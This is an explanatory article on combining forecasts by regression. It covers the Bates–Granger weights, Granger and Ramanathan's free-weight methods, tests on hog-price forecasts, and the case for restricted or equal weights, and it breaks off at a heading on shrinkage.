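# Combining forecasts by least squares and by least absolute deviations

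## How several forecasts are combined into one

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually as a weighted sum. The weights can come from expert judgement, a plain average, or a statistical estimate based on how earlier forecasts compared with actual outcomes. Forecasters who estimate the weights statistically mostly regress past outcomes on past forecasts, and they have two main ways of fitting the regression. Ordinary least squares (OLS) minimizes the sum of the squared errors over past data, while least absolute deviations (LAD) minimizes the sum of their absolute values.

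*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts at least to Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's true weight. In 1963 the statistician Barnard compared two ways of forecasting airline traffic, the then new Box–Jenkins time-series models and the older method of exponential smoothing. Box–Jenkins was more accurate, but, as the economist Clive Granger recalled in *Combining Forecasts* (2001), a simple average of the two beat both. In 1969 Bates and Granger asked whether unequal weights would do better still.

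*The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted in Granger (2001), argues against the habit of finding out which of two forecasts is better and discarding the other. The discarded forecast nearly always holds some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the better one ignores, or it may assume a different form for the relationship between the same variables, though in that case combining does not always help. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* illustrate the first case with a company that has one sales forecast from its econometricians and another that adds up the expectations of its regional sales managers. Neither group is likely to know everything the other does.

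### Errors, bias and accuracy

Weather forecasting is the most familiar example. Several computer models each forecast tomorrow's highest temperature in a town, and the forecaster uses a record of their past forecasts and the temperatures that followed to decide how much weight to give each model. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) does this routinely in its *National Blend of Models*, which combines the output of models from the National Weather Service and elsewhere. Experts set some of the weights, and others are based on each model's past accuracy. Veenhuis (2015) described a design in which the system keeps a running record of every model's errors at each point on the map, giving the most weight to recent days.

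The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a model forecasts 18 degrees and the temperature reaches 20, the error is +2. A forecast's bias is its long-run average error, and a forecast is unbiased if its bias is zero. A stable bias is easy to correct. For example, adding one degree to each forecast corrects a model that runs one degree too cold.

Two measures of forecast accuracy are the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors, and the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. A miss of 4 degrees counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1 degree in the MSE, but four times as much in the MAE. The MSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so for an unbiased forecast it equals the error variance.

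Accuracy measured in-sample, on the data used to choose the weights, can rank methods differently from accuracy measured out-of-sample, on data that played no part in choosing them. Only out-of-sample accuracy is a fair test of a forecast, according to the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, took forecasts of real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel, and formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters. For each group he estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of its record and tested them on the last third. The estimated weights necessarily beat the simple average on the data used for estimation, but the simple average won on the remaining data in more than half of the groups.

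The simple average gives every forecast the same weight, so with three forecasts each one counts for a third. It needs no record of past outcomes, and it is the benchmark for more complex methods. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, mentions that the Financial Times regularly reported such averages of economic forecasts.

### The Bates–Granger weight

Take two unbiased forecasts, f₁ and f₂, and put a weight λ on forecast 2 and 1 − λ on forecast 1:

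f = (1 − λ)f₁ + λf₂

Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combined forecast is the same weighted sum of the two errors, (1 − λ)e₁ + λe₂. Its average is therefore zero, and the combined forecast is unbiased too. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the two error variances and c for their covariance, which measures how far the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. The covariance equals ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation of the errors, a number between −1 and 1. The variance of the combined error is then

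V = (1 − λ)²σ₁² + λ²σ₂² + 2λ(1 − λ)c

Bates and Granger looked for the λ that makes V smallest. Setting the derivative of V with respect to λ to zero gives

−2(1 − λ)σ₁² + 2λσ₂² + 2(1 − 2λ)c = 0

and collecting the terms in λ gives the answer:

λ = (σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the two forecasts always miss by the same amount, so the solution really is a minimum. Putting it back into V gives the smallest variance that any such combination can reach:

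V = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

Now suppose that forecast 1 has an error variance of 4, forecast 2 has one of 9, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the temperature example, these variances correspond to typical misses of 2 and 3 degrees. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The weight on forecast 2 is (4 − 3)/(4 + 9 − 6) = 1/7, which leaves 6/7 for forecast 1. The combined error has a variance of 27/7, or about 3.86, slightly less than the 4 for forecast 1 alone. The simple average has a variance of (4 + 9 + 6)/4 = 4.75, which is worse than forecast 1 alone, because it puts far too much weight on the weaker forecast.

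The correlation drives these results, as the same two forecasts show when only ρ changes.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on forecast 1 | Weight on forecast 2 | Variance with best weights | Variance of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.86 | 4.75 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 3.11 | 5.95 |

With uncorrelated errors, even the simple average beats the better forecast. At a correlation of two thirds, forecast 2 adds nothing. At higher correlations its weight is negative, because forecast 2 tends to miss on the same side as forecast 1 but by more. If forecast 1 is 18 degrees and forecast 2 is 17, the outcome probably lies above 18, and the weights in the bottom row give a combined forecast of 18.64.

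When the two forecasts are equally accurate, their simple average is optimal whatever the correlation between their errors. Its error variance is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, which is below σ² unless the errors are perfectly correlated. For more than two forecasts, Wang and colleagues give the optimal weights as Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1), where Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones.

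The true variances are unknown, so forecasters replace them with averages from past errors. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, revisits an example from the 1969 paper, an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector. Two trend models, one linear and one exponential, forecast each year from 1950 to 1965 using only earlier data. The sum of squared errors was 263.3 for the linear trend, 84.4 for the exponential trend, and 78.8 for a combined forecast with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend.

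Much of that gain comes from reducing bias. The exponential forecasts were too high on average and the linear ones too low, so combining them cancelled part of each bias. Adding the average past error to each exponential forecast gave a total of 77.0 without any combining. When both sets of forecasts were corrected this way, the best weight on the linear trend became −0.22 and the total fell to 72.6. As Clements points out, the fixed weights of 0.16 and −0.22 come from the full record of errors, so no forecaster could have used them at the time.

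### The combining regression

The same weights come out of a regression, and the regression allows more freedom. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, credit the idea to Crane and Crotty in 1967 and its popularity to Granger and Ramanathan in 1984. The forecaster collects past outcomes and past forecasts and fits

yₜ = a + w₁f₁ₜ + w₂f₂ₜ + … + εₜ

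where yₜ is the outcome in period t, f₁ₜ and f₂ₜ are the forecasts of it, a is a constant, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and εₜ is what remains, the error of the combined forecast. Putting new forecasts into the fitted equation gives the combined forecast for the next period.

To recover Bates and Granger's weight, drop the constant, force two weights to sum to one, and subtract f₁ₜ from both sides. This leaves

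e₁ₜ = λ(f₂ₜ − f₁ₜ) + εₜ

The regression now measures how much of the gap between the two forecasts is, on average, error in forecast 1. If forecast 1 tends to be too low whenever forecast 2 is higher, λ is positive and forecast 2 gets some weight. The OLS estimate of λ is the Bates–Granger formula with each variance replaced by a sum of past squared errors, and the covariance replaced by the sum of the products of the two forecasts' past errors.

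OLS coefficients minimise the sum of the squared errors over the past record, and LAD coefficients minimise the sum of the absolute errors. The two criteria can favour different coefficients on the same record. Suppose that over four days one set of coefficients leaves errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 degrees, and another leaves an error of 4 degrees every day. The squared errors add up to 84 for the first set and 64 for the second, so the second is better by OLS. The absolute errors add up to 12 and 16, so the first is better by LAD. OLS coefficients can be calculated exactly with a matrix formula. LAD has no such formula, but a computer finds its coefficients quickly.

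The constant adds the same amount to every combined forecast, which corrects any bias left by the weighted forecasts. If the weights sum to one, unbiased forecasts give an unbiased combined forecast without a constant. If they sum to another value, the regression stretches forecasts that move too little or shrinks forecasts that move too much.

### What the forecaster has to choose

One option is to estimate the constant and all the weights from past data without restricting them. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, preferred this version of the three they compared. However, the weights can then be negative or add up to something other than one, which makes them hard to interpret.

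A forecaster can instead restrict the weights. Requiring them to sum to one gives the Bates–Granger solution, and also ruling out negative weights gives constrained least squares (CLS), whose weights can be read as percentages. Restrictions can never improve the fit to past data, but Weiss and colleagues report that CLS often forecasts better than OLS, especially when the individual forecasts are highly correlated. Equal weights are the most restrictive case because they leave nothing to estimate, and Elliott's results for groups of three forecasters suggest how large that advantage can be.

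The remaining choice is the loss function, the rule that sets how heavily each error counts. Squared errors are the convention and absolute errors the main alternative, though a forecaster for whom running short is worse than running over may want a rule that treats the two differently. Clements reports a theoretical result that if outcomes and forecasts jointly follow a normal distribution, or another with the same elliptical symmetry, the best weights are identical for almost every loss function and only the constant changes. Under that condition, OLS and LAD are estimates of the same weights, and any difference between them comes from how each method estimates those weights from a limited record. Where the condition fails, for example because large errors fall mostly on one side, the best weights may differ between the two methods.

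## The case for free least-squares weights

Granger and Ramanathan argued for free weights in 1984, almost two decades after forecasters began putting forecasts into regressions. Forcing the weights to sum to one can only worsen the fit to past data, and it prevents them from correcting some faults of the individual forecasts, such as a shared bias.

### Regressions on forecasts before 1984

Crane and Crotty (1967), in *A Two-Stage Forecasting Model*, forecast demand deposits, which are bank balances that customers can withdraw without notice. Their first stage was exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest value after each period, so that older values count less and less. They used this method to forecast the deposits, some of the variables that might explain them, or both. In the second stage they put these forecasts into a multiple regression together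 with lagged values of other variables. Each equation used only data that a forecaster would have had at the time, and they updated the coefficients as new data came in, a procedure now called backtesting. They reported that the method worked well on the deposits, while Clemen, in the annotated bibliography to his 1989 review, called the results acceptable.

Whether this was forecast combination depends on what went into the regression. If the smoothing model forecast only the explanatory variables, the regression contained no forecast of deposits at all, and there was nothing to combine. If it forecast deposits, the second stage with one other variable x was

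yₜ = a + w·sₜ + b·xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where sₜ is the smoothed forecast of yₜ. This has one forecast of the outcome and one raw predictor. But suppose that a colleague had forecast deposits from x alone, by the rule gₜ = c + d·xₜ₋₁. Regressing deposits on the two forecasts s and g would give the same fitted values as the equation above, because g is only x on another scale. With one extra variable, then, Crane and Crotty's second stage amounts to a combining regression. With several, it is more flexible than one, since it estimates a coefficient for every variable instead of a single weight for the colleague's whole forecast.

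Charles Nelson arrived at similar regressions in 1972 while asking a different question, whether the large econometric models of the day used all the available information. By Clemen's account, Nelson, and then Cooper and Nelson in 1975, combined an econometric forecast with one from an ARIMA model, a Box–Jenkins model that extrapolates a series from its own past. If the econometric forecast had already used all the information in that past, the ARIMA forecast would have added nothing, but for certain models it reduced the error significantly. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* still use the name "Nelson method" for the regression whose weights sum to one.

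Reinmuth and Geurts also proposed combining by regression, in a 1979 study of tourism. Given this study and Crane and Crotty's work, Clemen judged that Granger and Ramanathan's suggestion, "while timely, was not entirely original". He still counted their paper among the more influential of its time and wrote that a wave of econometric work on combining began with it. Granger and Ramanathan had shown that the usual ways of combining forecasts were all least-squares regressions with restrictions, which made it natural to ask what the restrictions were for.

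### Methods A, B and C

Granger and Ramanathan compared three regressions. Method A has free weights and no constant. Method B has no constant either, and its weights must sum to one. Method C has free weights and a constant. To write down their solutions, put the T past outcomes in a column y and the past forecasts in a matrix F, with a row for each period and a column for each forecast, and let 1 stand for a column of ones of whatever length is needed. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, give formulas equivalent to these, where u, v and w are the weights under Methods A, B and C:

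A: u = (F′F)⁻¹F′y

B: v = u − k(F′F)⁻¹1, with k = (1′u − 1) / (1′(F′F)⁻¹1)

C: w = u − a(F′F)⁻¹F′1, with a = 1′e / θ

In the last line, e = y − Fu is the column of Method A's errors and a is the constant. The number θ = T − 1′F(F′F)⁻¹F′1 is the sum of squared errors from regressing a column of ones on the forecasts, so it is small when some weighted sum of the forecasts hardly varies. Method B adjusts Method A's weights in proportion to the gap between their sum and one. Method C adjusts Method A's weights, and has a nonzero constant, only if Method A's errors do not sum to zero.

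Method B gives the Bates–Granger weights for any number of forecasts, not only for two. The combined error is again the weighted sum of the individual errors, so y − Fv = Ev, where E holds the past forecast errors in the same layout as F. Minimising v′E′Ev subject to 1′v = 1 gives

v = (E′E)⁻¹1 / (1′(E′E)⁻¹1)

This is the Bates–Granger formula with E′E in place of Σ, the matrix of error variances and covariances. Dividing E′E by T would give the averages of the squared errors and their cross-products without changing the weights. These averages include any bias in the forecasts, so a forecaster who first subtracts each forecast's average error, as Bates and Granger's theory of unbiased forecasts allows, will get somewhat different weights.

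Each method minimizes S, the sum of squared errors over the past record. Method A allows every set of weights that Method B allows, so its minimum is no higher than B's. Method C allows every combined forecast that Method A allows, since its constant can be set to zero, so its minimum is no higher than A's. Hence S(C) ≤ S(A) ≤ S(B) for any data.

A little more algebra gives the sizes of the two gaps. Method A's errors satisfy F′e = 0, the condition that defines a least-squares solution, so any other weights x without a constant give

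S(x) = S(A) + (x − u)′F′F(x − u)

Putting Method B's weights in place of x gives the first gap, and fitting a constant to what Method A leaves over gives the second:

S(B) − S(A) = (1′u − 1)² / (1′(F′F)⁻¹1)

S(A) − S(C) = (1′e)² / θ

Letting the weights sum to something other than one improves the fit unless the best-fitting weights already sum to one. Adding the constant improves it unless Method A's errors already average zero.

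### What the constant does

The sum of squared errors is at its minimum only if its derivative with respect to the constant is zero. That derivative is −2 times the sum of the errors, so Method C's errors over the past record average exactly zero, however biased the individual forecasts were. Method A's errors need not average zero, and Method B's do so only if the individual biases happen to cancel.

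Solving the same condition for a shows where the correction comes from. Let ȳ be the average past outcome, and b₁, b₂ and so on the average past errors of the individual forecasts. Then

a = (1 − Σw)·ȳ + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …)

where Σw is the sum of the weights. The second part corrects each forecast for its own bias, in proportion to its weight. The first part remains even if every forecast is unbiased. Substituting the formula for a into the combining regression gives

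combined forecast = w₁(f₁ + b₁) + w₂(f₂ + b₂) + … + (1 − Σw)·ȳ

The weights in this version, including the one on ȳ, always sum to one. The econometrician Francis Diebold interprets the constant as adding another forecast, the series' long-run mean, which receives the remaining weight. Method C is therefore equivalent to correcting every forecast for bias, adding the historical average to the set, and then applying Method B.

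Even a forecast as crude as the mean can improve a combination of unbiased forecasts. Suppose that a town's highest temperature on summer days averages 20 degrees with a variance of 16, and that two models each forecast the true temperature plus an independent error with a variance of 4. If the weights on the two models must sum to one, a half on each is best, and the MSE is 2. If a constant is allowed, the best weights are 4/9 on each model and 1/9 on the mean, and the MSE falls to 16/9, about 1.78. When both models forecast 26 degrees, the combined forecast is 25.3. It is lower because very high temperatures are rare, so a very high forecast is probably too high.

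The weights can also sum to more than one. Suppose each forecaster in the same town has allowed for this, and moves the model's figure a fifth of the way back to 20 degrees before announcing it. Each forecast is now as good as it can be on its own. The best combined forecast puts 5/9 on each and −1/9 on the mean, so two forecasts of 26 give 26.7. This is because each forecaster hedged towards the mean without knowing that the other's evidence pointed the same way. The simple average keeps this hedging and has an MSE of 1.92, compared with 1.78 for free weights. The same applies to any panel of careful forecasters with different information, which is a better reason for free weights than the fit to past data.

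All this assumes that the series has a long-run mean. A series is stationary if it fluctuates around a fixed average, with a spread and a pattern over time that do not change. Temperatures on summer days are close to stationary over a few years, but many economic series are not. Prices and output tend to drift upwards, so an average of their past values describes only their past level. If a price has doubled since the estimation period, even a small weight on ȳ pulls the combined forecast towards a level that the price may never return to. Method B avoids the problem, since adding ten to every individual forecast adds ten to the combined one. A forecaster who wants free weights for such a series can combine forecasts of its change from one period to the next, if the changes are stationary.

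Method A also puts weight on a forecast of zero. If its weights on the individual forecasts sum to 0.95, the combined forecast is always 5% closer to zero than the weighted average of those forecasts. This makes sense for a quantity that fluctuates around zero, such as a monthly stock return. For a temperature or a price, it is at best a rough way of correcting forecasts that run too high. When free weights don't sum to one, serial correlation in the outcomes can also pass into the combined errors, as Diebold showed in 1988.

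### The test on hog prices

Granger and Ramanathan tested their methods on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, using the quarters in the estimation sample and later ones. They found that free weights with a constant beat the common practice of making the weights sum to one.

Hog prices were a popular subject for such tests, largely because of a series of studies by Brandt and Bessler. In *Exercise 11*, a set of worked answers for a forecasting course, Fomby (2016) combines two forecasts from their 1983 study, one from an econometric model and one from an ARIMA model, for the 24 quarters from 1976 to 1981. He estimates the weights on the first sixteen quarters and uses them unchanged for the other eight. He reports Methods B and C and the simple average. The table adds Method A and the errors for the first sixteen quarters, calculated from the same data. Prices are in dollars per hundred pounds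 and averaged about 44 in the estimation period.

| Forecast | Constant | Weight on econometric model | Weight on ARIMA model | MSE, 1976–79 (in-sample) | MSE, 1980–81 (out-of-sample) | MAE, 1980–81 (out-of-sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometric model alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17.97 | 40.26 | 5.78 |
| ARIMA model alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.97 | 30.64 | 4.49 |
| Simple average | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.91 | 31.02 | 4.77 |
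| Method B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 10.72 | 29.81 | 4.35 |
| Method A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 10.00 | 30.73 | 4.38 |
| Method C | 2.89 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 9.93 | 29.16 | 4.32 |

In the estimation period, the three methods rank in the order that the proof requires. Most of the improvement over Method B comes from dropping the restriction on the weights, and the constant adds very little. Both models forecast too high on average, the econometric model by $2.09 and the ARIMA model by $0.43. Method B could not correct this, and its combined forecasts were $0.69 too high on average. Method A removed nearly all of this bias with weights that summed to 0.98, which takes about a dollar off a price of $44.

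Method C's constant of 2.89 is the sum of the two parts described above. The weights sum to 0.916, so the average price of 44.02 gets the remaining 0.084, which contributes 3.71. Correcting the two forecasts for bias subtracts 0.82. If hog prices had doubled to 88 and both models had forecast 88 exactly, Method C would have forecast about 83.5. The bias correction would account for 0.8 of the shortfall and the weight on the old mean for 3.7.

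Method C still had the lowest MSE and MAE on the eight later quarters. Fomby concludes that it was the best method overall and attributes this to bias in one or both of the individual forecasts. Method A fitted the first sixteen quarters better than Method B but forecast the next eight less accurately, and its MSE on those eight was slightly higher than that of the ARIMA model alone.

Method C's MSE is about 2% lower than Method B's, and that difference depends on one quarter. In the third quarter of 1980 the price jumped from 31.18 to 46.23, and every forecast in the table fell at least nine dollars short. That miss accounts for more than half of Method C's total squared error over the eight quarters. Without that quarter, the MSE is 15.5 for Method C, 15.4 for Method B and 14.8 for the ARIMA model alone. Method C did better in that quarter because it gave more weight to the econometric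 model, which missed by less, and because its constant raises low forecasts towards the mean.

The bias correction did not work as planned either. The ARIMA forecasts had been too high on average in the first period but were too low by 0.78 in the second, so correcting for the old bias lowered them further. Method C's errors average exactly zero over the first sixteen quarters, but over the next eight its forecasts were too low by 0.96 on average, compared with 0.51 for Method B. Eight quarters that include one large jump are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a bias measured in one period may not last into the next.

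Brandt and Bessler's own comparisons had favoured a simple average. According to Clemen's notes on their 1981 paper on hog prices, the average of the econometric, ARIMA and expert forecasts was the best they found, and it beat weighted averages of the first two.

### From past data to new data

The inequality S(C) ≤ S(A) ≤ S(B) applies to the data used to choose the weights, and it would hold even if the forecasts were worthless. Adding a column of random numbers to F as one more forecast would reduce the sum of squared errors on those data, or at worst leave it unchanged, although random numbers have no forecasting value. A better fit to past data is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a forecaster should free the weights.

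The ordering does carry over to new data if the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays the same and the record is long enough for the estimated weights to settle near the best ones. The temperature example met both conditions by assumption, since it took the variances as known. When both hold, Method C cannot do worse than Method B on average, and does better whenever the best weights do not sum to one or the forecasts have a lasting bias that Method B cannot cancel. With a short record, a restriction that is only roughly true may add less error than estimating the weights without it. Clemen replied to Granger and Ramanathan along these lines in 1986, with a study of GNP forecasts in which the restricted weights did slightly better.

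Colino, Irwin and colleagues (2012), in *Composite and Outlook Forecast Accuracy*, ran a longer test of all three regressions on hog prices. They combined the published price forecasts of four American outlook programs, which advise farmers, with forecasts based on futures prices and on two time-series models. Their quarterly data began in 1975 and ran to 2010 for three of the programs and to 2007 for the fourth. They used the first part of the data to fit the individual models, the second to find weights, and the third only to compare accuracy. They also re-estimated the weights over time, using either all the data so far or the latest sixty quarters.

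The combined forecasts generally beat the outlook programs' own forecasts, and the least-squares versions did well at intermediate horizons. At longer horizons, the advantage of most combined forecasts shrank, but the simple average largely kept its advantage. The other methods rarely beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin for any program or horizon.

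## The case for restricted or equal weights

A weight estimated from past data differs from the best weight, and the error tends to be larger when the record is short. A restriction replaces the estimate with a fixed value, which removes the variance of the estimate but adds bias if the value is wrong. When the value is only slightly wrong, removing the variance improves the forecast more than the bias harms it.

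### The price of a restriction and the price of an estimate

Take two unbiased forecasts whose weights sum to one, so that only λ, the weight on forecast 2, is left to choose. Let V be the error variance with the best λ, and let D be the variance of the difference between the two errors. With any other fixed weight λ₀, the error variance is

V + D(λ₀ − λ)²

The second term is the increase in expected squared error caused by a wrong restriction. For the simple average it equals (σ₁² − σ₂²)²/(4D), so it is small if the two forecasts are about equally accurate.

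Estimating λ has a price too. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one period to the next, a least-squares estimate from T past periods gives an average squared error on new data of V + V/(T − 2). The simple average is therefore better whenever

(σ₁² − σ₂²)²/(4D) < V/(T − 2)

With a long record, this condition means that the best weight is within one standard error of one half, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated weight.

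In the earlier example, with error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5, the simple average's error variance is 0.89 higher than that of the best weights, and estimated weights do better than the simple average once the record has seven periods. If the second forecast instead has an error variance of 5 and the correlation is 0.8, the gap is only 0.14, and the simple average does better than estimated weights for records of up to thirty periods, or seven and a half years of quarterly data. Real panels often look more like the second case because, as Wang and colleagues point out, individual forecasts usually come from overlapping information and similar methods.

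The error from estimating coefficients also grows with the number of forecasts, because each additional coefficient adds roughly V/T to the average squared error. With ten forecasts, Method C estimates eleven coefficients, Method B estimates nine, and the simple average estimates none.

### Clemen's reply and the F-test

In *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, Clemen (1986) argued against Granger and Ramanathan that restrictions may make sense for prediction because they can make the combined forecast more efficient, meaning that its errors vary less. Clemen tested this on forecasts of gross national product (GNP) from four econometric models, with weights that adapted as new data came in. The restricted combination was slightly more accurate.

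A small gain is roughly what we should expect. With four forecasts, Method B estimates two fewer coefficients than Method C. This lowers the error variance by about 2V/T, or 5% with forty quarters of data, and any error in the restriction makes the reduction smaller.

According to Clemen's 1989 review, Phillips advised in 1987 that forecasters should restrict the weights when the data do not seriously violate the restriction. Trenkler and Liski (1986), in a note with the same title as Clemen's paper, had already proposed a way to judge this, the F-test. The forecaster fits the regression with and without the restriction and calculates

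F = [(S_restricted − S_free)/q] / [S_free/(T − k)]

where S is the sum of squared errors, q is the number of restrictions and k is the number of coefficients in the free regression. If the restriction is right, F averages about 1. The forecaster keeps the restriction unless F exceeds a critical value, usually one that F would exceed only one time in twenty if the restriction were right. Trenkler and Liski called the result a pre-test forecast and reported that it has good statistical properties.

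In Fomby's hog-price data, the F test rejects neither the Method B restriction nor equal weights. Over the sixteen quarters of the estimation period, the F statistic against Method C is 0.5 for Method B, with a critical value of 3.8, and 0.9 for the simple average, with a critical value of 3.4. Method C then forecast the next eight quarters slightly better than either, though one price jump dominated those results. Sixteen quarters are too few for the test to detect a moderate error in a restriction, but they are also too few to estimate the weights well, so keeping the restriction by default is reasonable.

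### From the loosest restriction to the strictest

Making the weights sum to one assumes that the individual forecasts are unbiased, or that their biases cancel, and that the series' long-run mean should get no weight. In return, the combined forecast is unbiased whenever the individual forecasts are, and its errors are less prone to serial correlation. Giving the mean no weight does little harm when the series varies much more than the forecast errors do. In the earlier temperature example, the best weight on the mean was 1/9 because the temperature had a variance of only 16. With a variance of 1,600, the best weight would be about 1/800, and ignoring the mean would raise the MSE by only 0.0025. Even with a variance of 16, Method B is more accurate on average than Method C if the record has nineteen days or fewer.

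A forecaster can instead rule out negative weights without fixing their sum. Zou and colleagues, who also cap each weight at one, state that this assumes every forecast holds useful information and contributes positively. When some unrestricted weights would be negative, the best permitted weights include at least one that is exactly zero, so the forecaster has fewer forecasts to explain and maintain.

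Gunter (1992), in *Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations*, showed that the gain from either restriction depends on the number of past observations and on the average level of the series. Temperature forecasts show why the level matters when the weights are restricted to sum to one. If temperatures stay near 20 degrees, weights summing to 0.9 would miss by about two degrees every day, so a regression without a constant already puts the sum close to one, and imposing the restriction improves the forecasts little.

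Constrained least squares (CLS) imposes both restrictions, so the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and the highest individual forecast. With the earlier error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.9 in the past record, the Bates–Granger weights are 1.64 and −0.64, while CLS puts all the weight on forecast 1. If the true correlation is 0.9, the error variance is 4.00 with CLS and 3.11 with the Bates–Granger weights. If the true correlation is two thirds and the record overstated it by chance, the error variance is still 4.00 with CLS but about 6.0 with the Bates–Granger weights.

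CLS can also be understood as a correction to the estimated covariances. Zou and colleagues draw on Jagannathan and Ma, who showed that ruling out negative weights is equivalent to lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances and then using the ordinary formula. Here the restriction lowers the covariance from 5.4 to 4 and the second variance from 9 to 6.2, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

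Equal weights are the strictest restriction. The Bates–Granger formula gives equal weights only if every row of the covariance matrix Σ has the same sum. This holds if the forecasts are unbiased, all have the same error variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The simple average of n forecasts is then the best combination with weights summing to one, and its error variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the error variance of the average is 3 with two forecasts, 2.5 with four and 2.2 with ten, and it stays above 2 however many forecasts are added.

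Other patterns can give rows with equal totals. Suppose that three forecasts have error variances of 4, 4 and 5, that the covariance between the first two is 3, and that each has a covariance of 2 with the third. Every row of the covariance matrix then sums to 9. The third forecast is less accurate than the others, but it should get the same weight because its errors are less correlated with theirs.

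### Comparing the weight sets

Zou and colleagues compared these restrictions in theory, assuming that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the forecasts, possibly plus a constant. If the constant is not zero, only Method C is unbiased in general. If it is zero, Method C has the smallest bias, followed by Method A, and CLS has the largest. The bias falls between those of Method A and CLS when the weights must sum to one or when they must lie between zero and one, but the theory does not establish which of these two restrictions gives the smaller bias. Part of this ordering relies on the approximation that restricted least squares estimates are, on average, the permitted weights closest to the true ones.

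The variance of the combined forecast runs the other way for the three methods that have an exact formula. It is largest for Method C, smaller for Method A and smallest for Method B. The constant adds

σ²(1 − β)²/θ, with β = 1′F(F′F)⁻¹f

where σ² is the variance of the regression's errors, θ is the number from Method C's formula, and f is the column of new forecasts. Averaged over the past record, this comes to σ²/T, the price of one more coefficient.

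For weights between zero and one and for CLS, the paper gives only upper limits. For CLS, the expected squared error cannot exceed 2μ² + 3f′f, where μ is the expected outcome. Free weights and weights that merely sum to one have no such limit. The limit is very loose. For two forecasts of 20 degrees and an expected outcome of 20, it is 3,200, which corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. It rules out extreme errors but doesn't show which method will be more accurate in ordinary conditions.

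The simulations give a better idea of the sizes involved. Zou and colleagues generated 10,000 observations of an outcome that depends on a set of predictors plus noise with a variance of 1. Each candidate forecast came from a small model that used only three or four of the predictors. The settings varied in whether the predictors were normally distributed or heavy-tailed (occasionally taking extreme values), whether they were correlated, and whether the small models shared predictors, which made their forecasts more alike. The table gives the out-of-sample MSE for the settings in which the models together used all the predictors.

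| Predictors | Models share predictors | Free weights (Method A) | Sum to one (Method B) | Between zero and one | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | No | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | Yes | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 6.60 |
| Normal, correlated | No | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | No | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
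| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | Yes | 483.1 | 397.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | No | 5.65 | 6.63 | 5.49 | 6.17 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Yes | 60.0 | 153.8 | 5.94 | 6.76 |

With normal predictors, free weights were among the best and CLS was up to six times worse, largely because of the study's design. When the models use separate, uncorrelated predictors, each one forecasts a different part of the outcome, and the parts have to be added together. The ideal weight on each useful forecast is then one, so the ideal weights can sum to far more than one. CLS is a far more natural choice for a panel of economists who all forecast the whole of GNP.

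With heavy-tailed predictors and overlapping models, the free weights failed badly but CLS did not. Zou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Weights between zero and one were within 2% of the best of the four in every row of the table, which suggests that limiting the size of the weights provided the protection and that fixing their sum hurt CLS.

These simulations cannot show whether restricted or equal weights are better when records are short. With 10,000 observations, estimating even 38 weights adds only about 0.4% to the error variance when the predictors are normal. Clemen's forecasters had far fewer observations, so estimating weights would have added much more.

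Zou and colleagues advise choosing a restriction by its purpose. They recommend unrestricted weights for the best fit to past data, but say that stricter restrictions often improve out-of-sample forecasts. Weights that sum to one keep a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased, and non-negative weights suit a forecaster who wants to rely on only a few forecasts. In the simulations, CLS set between 40% and 89% of the weights to zero.

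They also propose a numerical method for choosing among the restrictions. The forecaster divides the data at random into three parts, fits the individual models on the first, and uses the second to estimate the weights under each restriction. The forecaster then uses the third to measure how wide an interval around each combined forecast must be to contain, say, 90% of the outcomes, and picks the restriction with the narrowest interval. For a time series, dividing the data in order of time would be safer, because a random division lets later periods influence the weights tested on earlier ones.

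### Shrinkage towards equal weights

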